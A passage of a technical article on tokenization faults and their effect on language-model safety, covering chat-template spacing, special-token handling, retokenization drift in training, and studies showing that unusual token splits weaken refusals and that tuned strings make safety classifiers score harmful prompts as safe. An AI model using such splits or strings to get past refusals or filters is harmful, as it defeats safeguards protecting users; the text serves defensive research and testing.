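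The rule about the first new token can also be too strict. With the altered merge order, "hug" is one token, but "hugs" is split into "h", "u" and "gs". After healing removes "hug", no token that begins with "hug" leads to the canonical form of "hugs", so the software must also allow shorter tokens, such as "h", and keep checking until the model has reproduced the removed text. Hayase and colleagues' method of sampling one byte at a time avoids these problems by considering every valid token sequence that could cover the end of the prompt, but it takes more computation.

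Healing also requires access to the model's token probabilities or control over which tokens it may choose. Customers of a hosted service often have neither, though they can delete a trailing space from a prompt. In a chat, the prompt normally ends with special tokens that open the assistant's reply, and the software must not back up over those. Healing is therefore useful in chats mainly when a developer has written the beginning of the reply.

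### Messages as one string or as separate lists

No ordinary token can cross a special token, so some services already save the token IDs of earlier text and reuse them up to the last special token, according to Zhang and Cao. The text on either side of a special token can still be encoded differently if one program adds a space that another leaves out.

Transformers encodes a conversation as one string and Mistral's library encodes each message separately, so the two produce the same IDs only if the template contains exactly the spaces that Mistral's encoder would have added. Mistral's *Tokenization* gives the layout for each version:

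| Version | Example of a model | Markers around the user's text | Space before user's text | Space after user's text | Space before assistant's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Ordinary text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| V2 | None with published weights | Special tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| V3 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Special tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| V3-Tekken | Mistral Nemo 12B Instruct | Special tokens | No | No | No |

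"V3" alone doesn't identify the layout, since V3 and V3-Tekken differ in two places. If a developer used the V3 template with Mistral Nemo, it would add a space before the message, changing "Hello" to " Hello" without any error. A list of blocked token IDs could then miss the first word of every message but still match the same word later.

The template may also depend on how another program handles spaces. With the first three layouts, the model's reply begins with a space, and Mistral warned that its templates assume this space is gone before the reply goes back into the conversation. If it isn't, the template adds a second one, and the model's next input contains two spaces where its training data had one.

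The versions also put the system prompt (the developer's instructions) in different places. By default, Mistral's library attaches it to the first user message in V1 and to the last one in the later versions shown here. Upgrading from V1 would therefore move the system prompt from the beginning of a long conversation to the end, unless the developer overrides the default. A safety test with only one user message would not reveal this change.

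Within that message, two line breaks separate the instructions from the user's words, and no special token marks the join, so a token could cross it. For example, if the instructions end with a full stop and the user's message begins with a file path such as "/home", the correct pattern for Mistral Small 3.1 puts the full stop, the line breaks and the slash in one chunk. If the earlier Tekken models use the same pattern, the user's first character could change how the end of the instructions is split into tokens.

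### A tokenizer number that selects a parser

Other software may use a Mistral tokenizer's version number to decide how to read the model's output. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, has to recognize when a model is calling a tool, such as a search function. For older Mistral tokenizers, it looks for a list of calls in JSON, a common format for structured data. From version 11 on, it looks for the function's name followed by its arguments in JSON. A change by patrickvonplaten (2025), in *[mistral_common] Add v11 tokenizer*, makes vLLM read the version number from the tokenizer and choose the matching rule.

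An automated reviewer suggested that vLLM log a warning and assume version 0 if it couldn't read the version number. patrickvonplaten declined, because tests in Mistral's library ensure that the number is readable. With that fallback, vLLM would have applied the old rule to a new model whose number it couldn't read, and probably missed the model's tool calls.

The new rule was also faulty because it stopped at the first closing brace, which patrickvonplaten noticed only after vLLM had accepted the change. For the arguments `{"filter": {"year": 2025}}`, it would return `{"filter": {"year": 2025}`, which is not valid JSON because the last brace is missing. The tool would most likely not run, and a safety monitor that reads only successfully parsed calls would have no record of what the model had tried to do.

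### Keeping a user's text ordinary

People sometimes type the written form of a special token, for example when they ask about chat templates. The model should receive those characters as ordinary text, which cannot begin or end a message.

Encoding messages separately makes it straightforward to keep user text from being read as special tokens. The software encodes the user's text with special-token recognition switched off, so any characters that spell out a marker become several ordinary tokens. It then adds the real markers by ID. Mistral's library has handled the markers around a user's message this way since V2.

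A program that builds the prompt as one string has a harder task. Tokenizers usually search for special tokens first, and the string doesn't record who wrote which part, so the program has to handle any special tokens written in the user's text before it applies the template. OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error by default if a text contains the written form of a special token, but the developer can choose to have it encoded as ordinary text. Transformers has an option called split_special_tokens for the same purpose. Deleting the characters is worse because the model then receives a different message from the one the user wrote.

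A program can treat different strings as special depending on which files it reads. TokTier (2026), the Python package index page for Zhang and Cao's software, describes seven reserved strings in a Qwen3.5 tokenizer that appear only in a separate configuration file, not in tokenizer.json. TokTier's Python version now encodes each of these strings as one ID, while its Rust version follows tokenizer.json and encodes them as ordinary text. A team can check its own service by encoding a user message that contains every reserved string and confirming that no reserved IDs appear in the user's part of the input.

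### Decoding an answer and encoding it again

A model generates its answer one token at a time and may choose a non-canonical sequence, meaning one the tokenizer would not produce from the same text. In an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025), a model generates "HAVING" as the tokens H and AVING. If software decodes these tokens to text and encodes the text again, the tokenizer returns HAV and ING.

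Agent software repeatedly converts tokens to text and back. It decodes the model's output to check for a tool call, runs the tool, adds the result to a list of messages, and encodes the whole list for the next call. The vLLM project describes two further ways the tokens can change. The software converts a tool call into structured data and later writes it out again, which can change its spacing or even repair the model's error. Different programs may also apply different chat templates to the same messages. Microsoft, whose Agent Lightning software trains agents, warns that the tokens for identical requests can vary substantially between frameworks.

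In ordinary use, the model then reads its own earlier words split into slightly different tokens. The service also loses some speed, because the prefix cache looks up earlier work by token ID and finds no match after the first changed token. A filter based on token IDs that blocked the sequence HAV, ING would miss "HAVING" in the model's answer but detect it one call later, when the same answer came back as part of the conversation.

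Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the change. In this kind of training, the model generates an answer, a program scores it, and the trainer adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to choose the tokens of high-scoring answers. A trainer that has encoded the text again adjusts the probabilities of HAV and ING, which the model never chose. Many training methods compensate for small differences between the model that wrote the answer and the model being updated by using a ratio for each token:

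ratio = p_new(token) / p_old(token)

The software recorded p_old for H and AVING, so it has no matching values for HAV and ING. According to vLLM, this is why a token-by-token correction cannot repair the drift. Both splits of "HAVING" have two tokens, so the lists have the same length and the program continues normally. When the lengths differ, training may stop with an error, as Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes.

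NVIDIA also lists re-encoding text between calls as a cause of mismatched probabilities in training. The mechanism is well established, but how much it matters in practice is less clear. vLLM and Hugging Face both report unstable training without publishing an experiment that isolates this cause, and vLLM says only that the mismatch is "possibly" responsible. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but neither the vLLM article nor the Hugging Face article measures refusals.

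The remedy is to keep the original token IDs. LMSYS (2026) calls this principle "token-in-token-out", meaning that the trainer should evaluate exactly the sequence that the model received and produced. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has had an option, return_token_ids, that returns the IDs of the prompt (after the template is applied) and of the answer along with the usual text. The remedy works only if the provider returns the IDs, and Microsoft notes that OpenAI's public interface does not.

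Hugging Face states the principle as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The agent's software keeps one growing list of token IDs and decodes the model's output only to look for tool calls. To get the IDs for a tool result and the markers around it, the software applies the chat template to a dummy conversation twice, once with the result and once without, and adds the extra IDs to its list. This works if the longer version begins with the same IDs as the shorter one.

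Hugging Face tested this condition on the templates of 19 model families, and 18 passed. Qwen3's template failed because it adds an empty reasoning block only when the assistant's message is the last one, so the block disappears once a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixed this.

The rule cannot cover an agent that replaces its earlier conversation with a summary, because the model then continues from a sequence it did not generate. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the summary as a prompt and training only on what follows, which may leave a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands.

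### Comparing tokenizer engines

Tokenization was long a small part of the computing work, but Zucker (2026) notes in *tokenizers v1* that it can now slow down training on massive datasets and services that process many requests or long inputs. Programmers have therefore written faster engines, programs that apply an existing model's vocabulary and rules. A new engine is useful only if it returns the same token IDs as the one it replaces.

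Zhang and Cao compared the tokenizer engine Gigatoken with Hugging Face's Tokenizers library. Each comparison covered one document and one of 11 tokenizer families. The engines disagreed in 558 of 41.8 billion comparisons, or about one in 75 million. Zhang and Cao traced every disagreement they had archived to the engines' different versions of Unicode data.

An engine with an older table has no entry for a newly added letter, so it treats the letter as a symbol and splits the word there. The overall rate is low because these characters are rare on the web, but the problem could affect many messages from someone who writes in a script that Unicode added recently.

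Zhang and Cao made the same kind of mistake in their own software. Some of its tables came from Unicode 15.0, while the Hugging Face engine used 16.0, and the two disagreed on about 9,700 characters. Sixty million artificial tests missed the problem because the test generator used the old tables and never produced the affected characters. Two hours of testing on real web text revealed it. Later releases use a fixed version of the Unicode data, and TokTier reports that a corrected Gigatoken engine matched the Hugging Face IDs in all 41.8 billion further comparisons. As of October 2026, TokTier's certified reference versions of the Tokenizers library are 0.22.2, 0.23.2 and 0.23.3, so its results don't establish whether version 1 returns the same IDs.

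Matching IDs can hide a fault in the pre-tokenizer. If an engine cuts a chunk in the wrong place but no merge rule would have joined text across the cut, the IDs are still correct. They become wrong only when a later text has a possible merge there. Zhang and Cao therefore compared chunk boundaries as well as IDs, and found a bug that smaller tests had missed, even though six characters were enough to reproduce it.

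They also found that the output of a widely used Rust tokenizer depended on what it had encoded before. After encoding a text of at least 4,096 characters, it could return the wrong token IDs for a longer text that began the same way. Growing conversations normally follow this pattern, and 39 of 40 sampled sessions were affected. The wrong output had the right number of tokens, so counting them did not reveal the error. A stored reference test run in a freshly started program would also have passed.

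TokTier guards against such faults by re-encoding a random sample of live requests with the Hugging Face engine and comparing the token IDs. With 5% sampling, the chance of catching at least one faulty request is about 49% after 13 such requests and 88% after 42. Zhang and Cao's trials with deliberately inserted faults produced similar results.

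## How far a model's behaviour depends on where text is split

Most wrong splits give the model the same characters as the canonical tokenization but in different pieces, which may or may not change its response. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tested this in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* by splitting the same prompts in many ways and recording changes in the model's predictions, refusals and internal activity.

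A split's depth is the number of tokens it adds to the canonical split. If the canonical form of "hugs" is one token, "hug" plus "s" has depth 1, and four single letters have depth 3. Depth misses some changes. If the canonical split of "HAVING" is "HAV" plus "ING", then "H" plus "AVING" has depth 0 because it also has two tokens.

### The effect of one split

For each test sentence, Wolf and colleagues chose a continuation, called the target, and calculated its negative log-likelihood (NLL):

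NLL = −ln p(target | prompt)

The unit is the nat, and a higher value means a less likely target. If a new split changes the NLL by Δ, the target's probability changes by a factor of e^(−Δ):

p(target | new split) = e^(−Δ) × p(target | canonical split)

One experiment used the base version of OLMo-2-7B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. It covered 526 places in 20 sentences where two tokens from the vocabulary could replace one, and tested each replacement separately.

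| Split | Change in NLL | Change in probability | A target that had a 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +0.11 nats | About 10% lower | 9.0% |
| Most harmful | +4.02 nats | About 56 times lower | 0.18% |

Most splits had little effect, and 39.2% of them made the target more likely. The most harmful split divided "river" into "riv" and "er" in the sentence "The river had carved a deep canyon over". Among the splits that made the target less likely, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total increase in negative log-likelihood.

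It is hard to predict which splits will matter. The sentence itself explained 17.9% of the variance in the effect, and adding seven properties of the split, such as the token's length and frequency and the position of the cut, raised that only to 21.0%. Results for Wikipedia prose were close to those for the 20 sentences, but in Python code the median change was +0.29 nats, which lowers the target's probability by about a quarter.

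Later training changes which splits affect a model's behaviour. After being fine-tuned as assistants, OLMo 2 and the Llama-based Tulu 3 retained 30% to 44% of their base models' pattern of sensitivity, and Olmo 3 retained about 10%. A list of words whose splits affect a base model would therefore be a poor guide to the chat model built from it.

### Many splits in one sentence

The next experiment split one more token at each step until the sentence had 20 extra tokens. Wolf and colleagues generated 50 random sequences of this kind for each of 16 sentences. The target became less likely with depth in every sentence, but at very different rates:

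| Source of the variation in NLL change | Share |
|---|---|
| A rise with depth common to all sentences | 36% |
| Differences between sentences | 43% |
| Which tokens the random sequence happened to split | 21% |

At depth 20, the average change had a standard deviation of 3.9 nats between sentences, compared with 2.0 nats between random sequences for the same sentence. In nine sentences each further split tended to do more damage than the one before, in four it did less, and in three there was no clear trend. An average effect per added token would therefore be of little use for predicting the effect on a particular prompt.

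### Evidence that models understand unfamiliar splits

Earlier experiments suggest that chat models cope well with unfamiliar splits. *Broken Tokens?* compares three models on 20 benchmarks and reports how much of their normal score they kept:

| Chat model | Random splits | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

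The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. With random splits, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 85.4% to 48.4% on a set of easy science questions but by only about two points on a test of open-ended answers.

Some unfamiliar splits even helped. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so the groups often don't line up with thousands and millions. Grouping them from the right raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

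Models become robust to odd splits when developers fine-tune them on instructions and answers. In *Broken Tokens?*, both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 could repeat more than 90% of oddly split words correctly, but neither could reliably tell such a word from a real misspelling. A base model tends to continue the apparent misspellings and soon produces nonsense, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however badly the user writes. This fluency depends on the chat template. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model without one, 7% of the words in its answers to oddly split prompts were spelled correctly, compared with 79% after the same training with a template.

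Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared OLMo-2-7B's internal state at the end of a prompt under the canonical split and under random ones, at different points in its training. The states grew closer during training in every layer they examined except the last, where they moved further apart. The model usually still recognized the task, but its answers changed. It did better on programming problems with the canonical split on average, but it solved a few only with a non-canonical one. A stored test can therefore switch between pass and fail when the split changes, even if the model's general ability stays the same.

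Robustness in English doesn't carry over evenly to other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covers 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal score, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words normally take more tokens. Most of the loss remained when the new split had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so it came largely from the changed boundaries rather than the extra length. The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters.

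Small models can be even more fragile. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. Splitting the test questions randomly then reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. When they varied the splits during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions, and it didn't fall on canonically split ones.

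### When understanding survives but refusal does not

A safety-trained model can be less likely to refuse a harmful request when the same text is split into tokens in an unusual way. Benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning would not reveal this, because the model still understands the request.

Wolf and colleagues looked for the cause inside the chat version of OLMo-2-7B. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity at the end of canonically split prompts. The refusal probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the topic probe assigns a harmful prompt to one of six subjects. They then applied both probes to 63 new harmful prompts:

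| Split of the prompt | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the worst case | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Worst case for refusals | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Much of the information about the topic survived, judged against the 35% accuracy of always guessing the most common topic. Worst-case splits damaged this information no more than random splits did, but they reduced the refusal signal much more. With the worst-case splits, the probe classified about two thirds of the harmful prompts as harmless.

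Another experiment tested whether the missing signal caused the failures. The researchers took 80 prompts that the model had answered unsafely and added the refusal signal to its internal activity. The model then refused 78.7% of them, while adding a random signal of the same strength produced no refusals. The model could evidently still refuse, but the unusual splits had failed to trigger a refusal. Adding the signal also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so it would be a poor defence.

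### Training a model to agree with itself

The defence that Wolf and colleagues propose, consistency training, teaches the model to respond to every split of a prompt as it already responds to the canonical one. Their main version works as follows:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and give it a prompt in canonical form. Save its answer, up to 128 tokens.
2. Split the same prompt in eight random ways, leaving the chat template's own tokens unchanged. On average, these splits have 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one.
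3. Give the model in training each version of the prompt, followed by the saved answer. At every position in the answer, compare its probabilities for the next token with those of the reference.
4. Keep the canonical version and the two splits with the largest differences, and adjust the model to reduce those differences.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, added up over the positions in the answer:

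d = Σ p_ref(v) × ln(p_ref(v) / p_new(v))

The sum at each position runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose there were only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. If the reference gave them probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the model in training gave each 50%, d would be about 0.49 nats. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. With the canonical version as d₀ and the two worst splits as d₁ and d₂, the training loss is

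loss = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

Including d₀ keeps the model close to its original behaviour on normally split text. The method needs no human-written answers or safety labels, but it needs harmful prompts, because otherwise the model is never trained to refuse them under unusual splits. It also assumes that the original model refuses correctly when text is split normally, because training would teach the new model to imitate any unsafe answers the original gives.

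Two other versions compare internal states instead of probabilities. One uses only the state at the end of the prompt, and the other also uses the states during the answer.

### Why only the prompt should be split

Wolf and colleagues prove that splitting the prompt at random does not change what an ideal model should learn. The right answer depends on the prompt's text, and the software chooses the split without reference to the answer. The split therefore provides no information about what comes next, and the lowest possible loss is the same as in ordinary training:

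lowest loss with split prompts = H(answer | prompt)

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for a model that knows the true probabilities. If the software also splits the answers at random, the model has to predict the pieces as well as the text:

lowest loss with split answers = H(answer | prompt) + H(split | answer)

In the toy vocabulary, "hugs" has five possible splits. If training used them equally often, the last term would be ln 5, about 1.61 nats for that word, and training could not remove it. The model would do best by writing "hugs" in all five ways. In practice, models trained on heavily split answers did produce non-canonical tokens, at rates between 42% and 92%, compared with less than 0.1% when only the prompts were split.

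The proof applies to an ideal model with unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that brief fine-tuning will leave a real model's other abilities unchanged.

### Results and costs in three model families

Wolf and colleagues tested the three versions of the defence on 200 harmful prompts that they had kept out of training, looking for the worst-case splits separately for each trained model. They also measured changes in MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions), shown here in percentage points:

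| Model | What training compares | Unsafe answers, before → after | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probabilities | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | State at end of prompt | 32.0% → 1.5% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | States at end of prompt and in answer | 32.0% → 0.5% | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Probabilities | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
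| Gemma-3-4B | State at end of prompt | 38.5% → 4.0% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | States at end of prompt and in answer | 38.5% → 9.5% | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Probabilities | 40.0% → 2.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | State at end of prompt | 40.0% → 3.2% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | States at end of prompt and in answer | 40.0% → 4.0% | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |

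Every version greatly reduced unsafe answers, but the two smaller models lost a lot of capability. The version that made Gemma safest removed most of its ability in school mathematics, where it had scored 74.5%. Versions that also used the states during the answer avoided the largest losses.

The trained Llama models also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Their refusal rate on these requests rose from 6% to between 11% and 19%. With the probability version, OLMo's rate hardly changed and Gemma's did not rise.

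The rate of unsafe answers depended on the training data. Without harmful prompts, training on probabilities reduced OLMo's rate only to 31.5%. With harmful prompts but much milder splits, averaging 1.28 times the canonical length, the rate was 16.5%. More splits of each prompt did not make up for having fewer prompts. In a test with randomly sampled answers, Llama's rate was 20.6% instead of 2.2% when the researchers trained it on an eighth as many prompts, with eight times as many splits of each.

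After training on the full mixture, the original refusal probe again recognized most harmful prompts under worst-case splits. Its accuracy on OLMo rose from 31.7% to 92.1% for the probability version and 98.4% for the version that compares states at the end of the prompt. Training on harmless prompts alone brought the internal states for different splits much closer together, but the probe's accuracy was only 33.3%, so general similarity between the states was not enough to preserve the refusal signal.

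The protection also does not extend to every attack. The probability version made Gemma and OLMo more vulnerable to one kind of attack that adds text to the prompt, so a team that used it would need to repeat its other safety tests.

The absolute rates are uncertain because an automatic classifier judged the answers. A person checked 56 answers that the classifier had marked unsafe in an earlier round and found only 39 harmful. The testing software also assembled prompts incorrectly. It omitted the marker that opens the assistant's turn when generating answers, and it left out a line break when searching for worst-case splits. After the researchers corrected both faults and repeated the tests, the untrained OLMo model's rate of unsafe answers fell from the published 56.5% to 40.0%.

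### Why accidental changes need their own measurements

The splits in these experiments differ from those a library fault produces. Random splitting can affect every word in a prompt, and someone chooses a worst-case split because it makes the model fail. A faulty library applies the same wrong rule every time, so it may split most text correctly but always mis-split a particular word or script. The Llama 3 fault added two tokens to " Arthropoda", while the random splits in consistency training more than tripled the length of the whole prompt.

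Wolf and colleagues' closest evidence on small changes comes from prompts with one or two extra splits. A refusal probe was correct on 98.7% of these, compared with 100% of canonical prompts and 81.2% of deeply split ones. This suggests that a few extra splits usually do little harm. However, the result comes from one model, and the probe measures an internal signal, not actual refusals. The researchers also did not recalculate the result after correcting their template.

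Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, came closer to imitating a faulty library. They changed the rules that the tokenizer of Qwen-2-7B applied to all text, leaving the model itself alone:

| Tokenizer rule | Science questions (ARC) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Czech–English translation | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original merge list | 0.869 | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
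| Merge list in random order | 0.853 | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.245 |
| Nearly all merges deleted | 0.860 | 0.628 | 0.531 | 0.170 |
| Single characters | 0.860 | 0.624 | 0.520 | 0.399 |

The last column shows how closely the model's continuations of scientific papers resemble the human originals. This similarity score fell sharply under all three altered rules, while the multiple-choice scores fell by less than four points. A team that checked a new tokenizer only with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss severe damage to longer answers.

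Milder changes affected the model much less. Even deleting more than 100,000 merges from a tokenizer with about 150,000 tokens left its performance fairly stable. Discarding the merge list and always taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits, as WordPiece does, also had little effect. A systematic change to the splitting rule can therefore do almost no harm or ruin performance, depending on the splits it produces.

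Sawada and Goyal did not measure refusals, and Wolf and colleagues did not test splits caused by a real library fault. Both sets of results also apply only when the model still receives the whole text. A classifier that receives "ﬁ" as an unknown token has lost those letters and cannot recover them, however well it handles unfamiliar splits.

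## Safety test suites after a tokenizer change

Without published refusal rates for real library faults, a team that changes its tokenizer has to rely on its own safety tests. These usually form a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that the team reruns after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the suite from core uses and earlier failures, and running it whenever the model, the provider or the prompt template changes. The tokenizer library isn't among those triggers, although upgrading it can change a filter's input as much as a new template can.

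### What a stored test contains

A stored test for a classifier has at least four parts. This one is invented:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input text | "How do I get into my ex-partner's email account?" |
| Chat template | The classifier's template, with no system prompt |
| Expected verdict | Block |
| Threshold | Block at a score of 0.5 or above |

The test stores its input as characters, so every run tokenizes the text again with the installed tokenizer version. Storing the score along with the verdict is useful because "block" looks the same at 0.51 as at 0.97.

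A suite also needs harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmful requests alone cannot distinguish a model that refuses correctly from one that refuses everything.

### Three ways a tokenizer change can spoil a test

The filter may have become worse. If a classifier loses its table of character replacements, a harmful message containing the single character "ﬁ" may score below the threshold, and the test should then fail.

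A test may also stop checking what it was written to check. Suppose a classifier reads long messages in separate windows of 512 tokens, and a test places a harmful passage at tokens 490 to 530 to see whether the filter catches a passage split between two windows. If a new tokenizer needs 30% more tokens, the passage moves to about tokens 637 to 689, entirely inside the second window. The filter blocks it easily, and the test passes even though the passage is no longer split.

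Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, reports a similar accident. One experiment used 300 texts of 2,152 to 6,098 characters, each with a harmful passage at the beginning, middle or end of harmless material. The test software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, so in 200 of them the classifiers scored only harmless material. The monitor under test still raised alarms because the harmless material was unusual enough to change the scores. The limit was in characters, but a token limit could cause the same accident after a tokenizer change.

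Finally, the test harness (the software that runs the suite) and the live system may tokenize differently. If the harness still has release 0.19.0 of the Tokenizers library and the service has 0.19.1, the suite isn't testing the system that customers use. The harness may also assemble prompts incorrectly, as Wolf and colleagues' did, or misread the answers. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens each, hidden reasoning used up the limit, and none of the models returned a valid safety score for any of 100 prompts. In an earlier run, Leong's software had recorded empty answers like these as 1.0, the most dangerous score, so some models seemed to flag everything. With a limit of 500 tokens, the three models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

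### Strings tuned to an old tokenizer

Some suites include tuned strings, which testers find by searching for tokens that, when added to a harmful prompt, make a particular classifier score it as safe. Testers keep each string in the suite to record a known weakness, with "block" as the expected verdict.

Such strings rarely carry over to another classifier. Leong took 50 that had worked against a DeBERTa classifier and tried them on Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. None changed its verdict to safe. The different tokenizers may be part of the reason. Llama Guard's tokenizer split 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens into 1.73 times as many tokens on average, so a 20-token sequence became about 35 tokens. Replacing one DeBERTa token could then move several token boundaries in Llama Guard's input. Leong suggested this explanation but did not test it or measure the ratio on the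 tuned strings. The two classifiers also differ in size, design and training data.

If the explanation is right, a tuned string could also stop working on the same classifier after a tokenizer change. Suppose a harmful prompt with an old string used to score 0.02 and now scores 0.96, so the test passes. The classifier's weights may be unchanged. The new tokenizer splits the string into different tokens, so the combination that produced the low score is no longer in the input. The team may conclude that someone has fixed the weakness, even though a string tuned to the new tokenizer might work as well as the old one did.

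Comparing the input's token IDs before and after the change helps to interpret the pass. If the IDs are the same, the classifier itself has changed its response to that input, which is some evidence of a stronger filter. If they differ, the test may be stale, and the team needs a string tuned to the current version to tell whether the weakness remains.

### Monitoring the scores of live traffic

A suite covers only the texts that someone thought to store. The main part of Leong's study tests a complementary method, which watches a classifier's scores on a stream of messages and needs no labels:

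1. The monitor stores the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference.
2. It keeps an equally large window of the most recent scores.
3. After each message, it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two sets of scores.
4. It raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold based on 50 streams in which nothing changed.

The statistic is

D = max |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

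where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, and the maximum runs over every possible s. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3.

Leong ran 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased harmful prompts. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. In 694 trials (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm on a control stream without a change. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The other 106 trials failed because of false alarms, and no changes were missed. The false alarm rate on control streams was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, a more varied mix of harmless text raised the rate from 4.3% to 23.4%, and setting the threshold on similar text lowered it to 2.6%.

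The changed prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so, as Leong notes, the trials test whether the monitor detects changed scores, not lower accuracy. None of the five changes was a new tokenizer, but the formula shows which tokenizer faults the monitor could detect. If a fault changes the scores of a share q of the messages and nothing else changes, it can add at most q to D, apart from chance variation. A classifier that suddenly gave every message the same score would probably trigger an alarm within one window. If Hindi messages made up 2% of the traffic, a fault confined to them could add at most 0.02 to D, and one of Leong's thresholds was 0.292. Detecting rare, clustered differences like those in Mistral Small 3.1 therefore requires stored tests.

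### Ten misses before, twelve after

Suppose a team runs 500 harmful prompts through its filter before and after a tokenizer change. The old system misses 10 and the new one misses 12, so the detection rate falls from 98.0% to 97.6%. Comparing the verdicts prompt by prompt gives more detail:

| | New system blocks | New system misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system blocks | 481 | 9 | 490 |
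| Old system misses | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 488 | 12 | 500 |

The new system repaired seven misses and introduced nine. The total rose by only two because the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out.

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same examples. It ignores the 484 prompts on which the systems agree and asks whether the other 16 lean towards one system. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version of the test when fewer than 25 examples have changed. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 9 would be

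p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + … + C(16,7)] / 2^16 ≈ 0.80

where C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 16. The result gives no evidence that either system misses more harmful prompts overall. With 16 changes, p falls below 0.05 only if at least 13 go the same way. Thirteen new misses and three repairs would have doubled the total from 10 to 20.

The p-value would be 0.80 whether the nine new misses were unrelated borderline prompts or nine of the suite's ten Hindi prompts, because the test doesn't measure what the misses have in common. Someone therefore has to read each one, look for a shared language, character, format or length, and judge how much harm each could do.

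### Research on negative flips

A negative flip is an example that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all examples that are negative flips. For the invented filter, that is 9/500, or 1.8%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides instead by the number of examples the old model got right, which gives 9/490. The two rates are close here but can differ a lot when the old model got many examples wrong.

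Even a trivial update can cause negative flips, where answers go from right to wrong. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned the same BERT model again, changing only the random seed. On four language tasks, between 2.3% and 4.2% of answers flipped this way. On one task, 4.17% did, even though accuracy was 86.03% both times.

Converting a model to another format can have a similar effect. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) compared an image classifier with a compressed version on the same 7,854 inputs. The conversion fixed 102 errors and introduced 114, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. Rane had first run the original model twice and got the same decisions, which ruled out the test software as the cause of the changes.

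Rane also looked for a small set of inputs that would reveal such changes. Testing on the 200 inputs where the original model's top two answers were closest detected all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, with no false alarms on the 35 exact conversions that changed none. A team could store prompts that score close to its filter's threshold, but these shouldn't be the whole suite. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence only partly explains which examples flip, and that no single signal worked best across tasks and updates. A tokenizer fault may also affect a word or script that the old filter handled confidently, so the suite needs examples of unusual characters and of every language the service supports.

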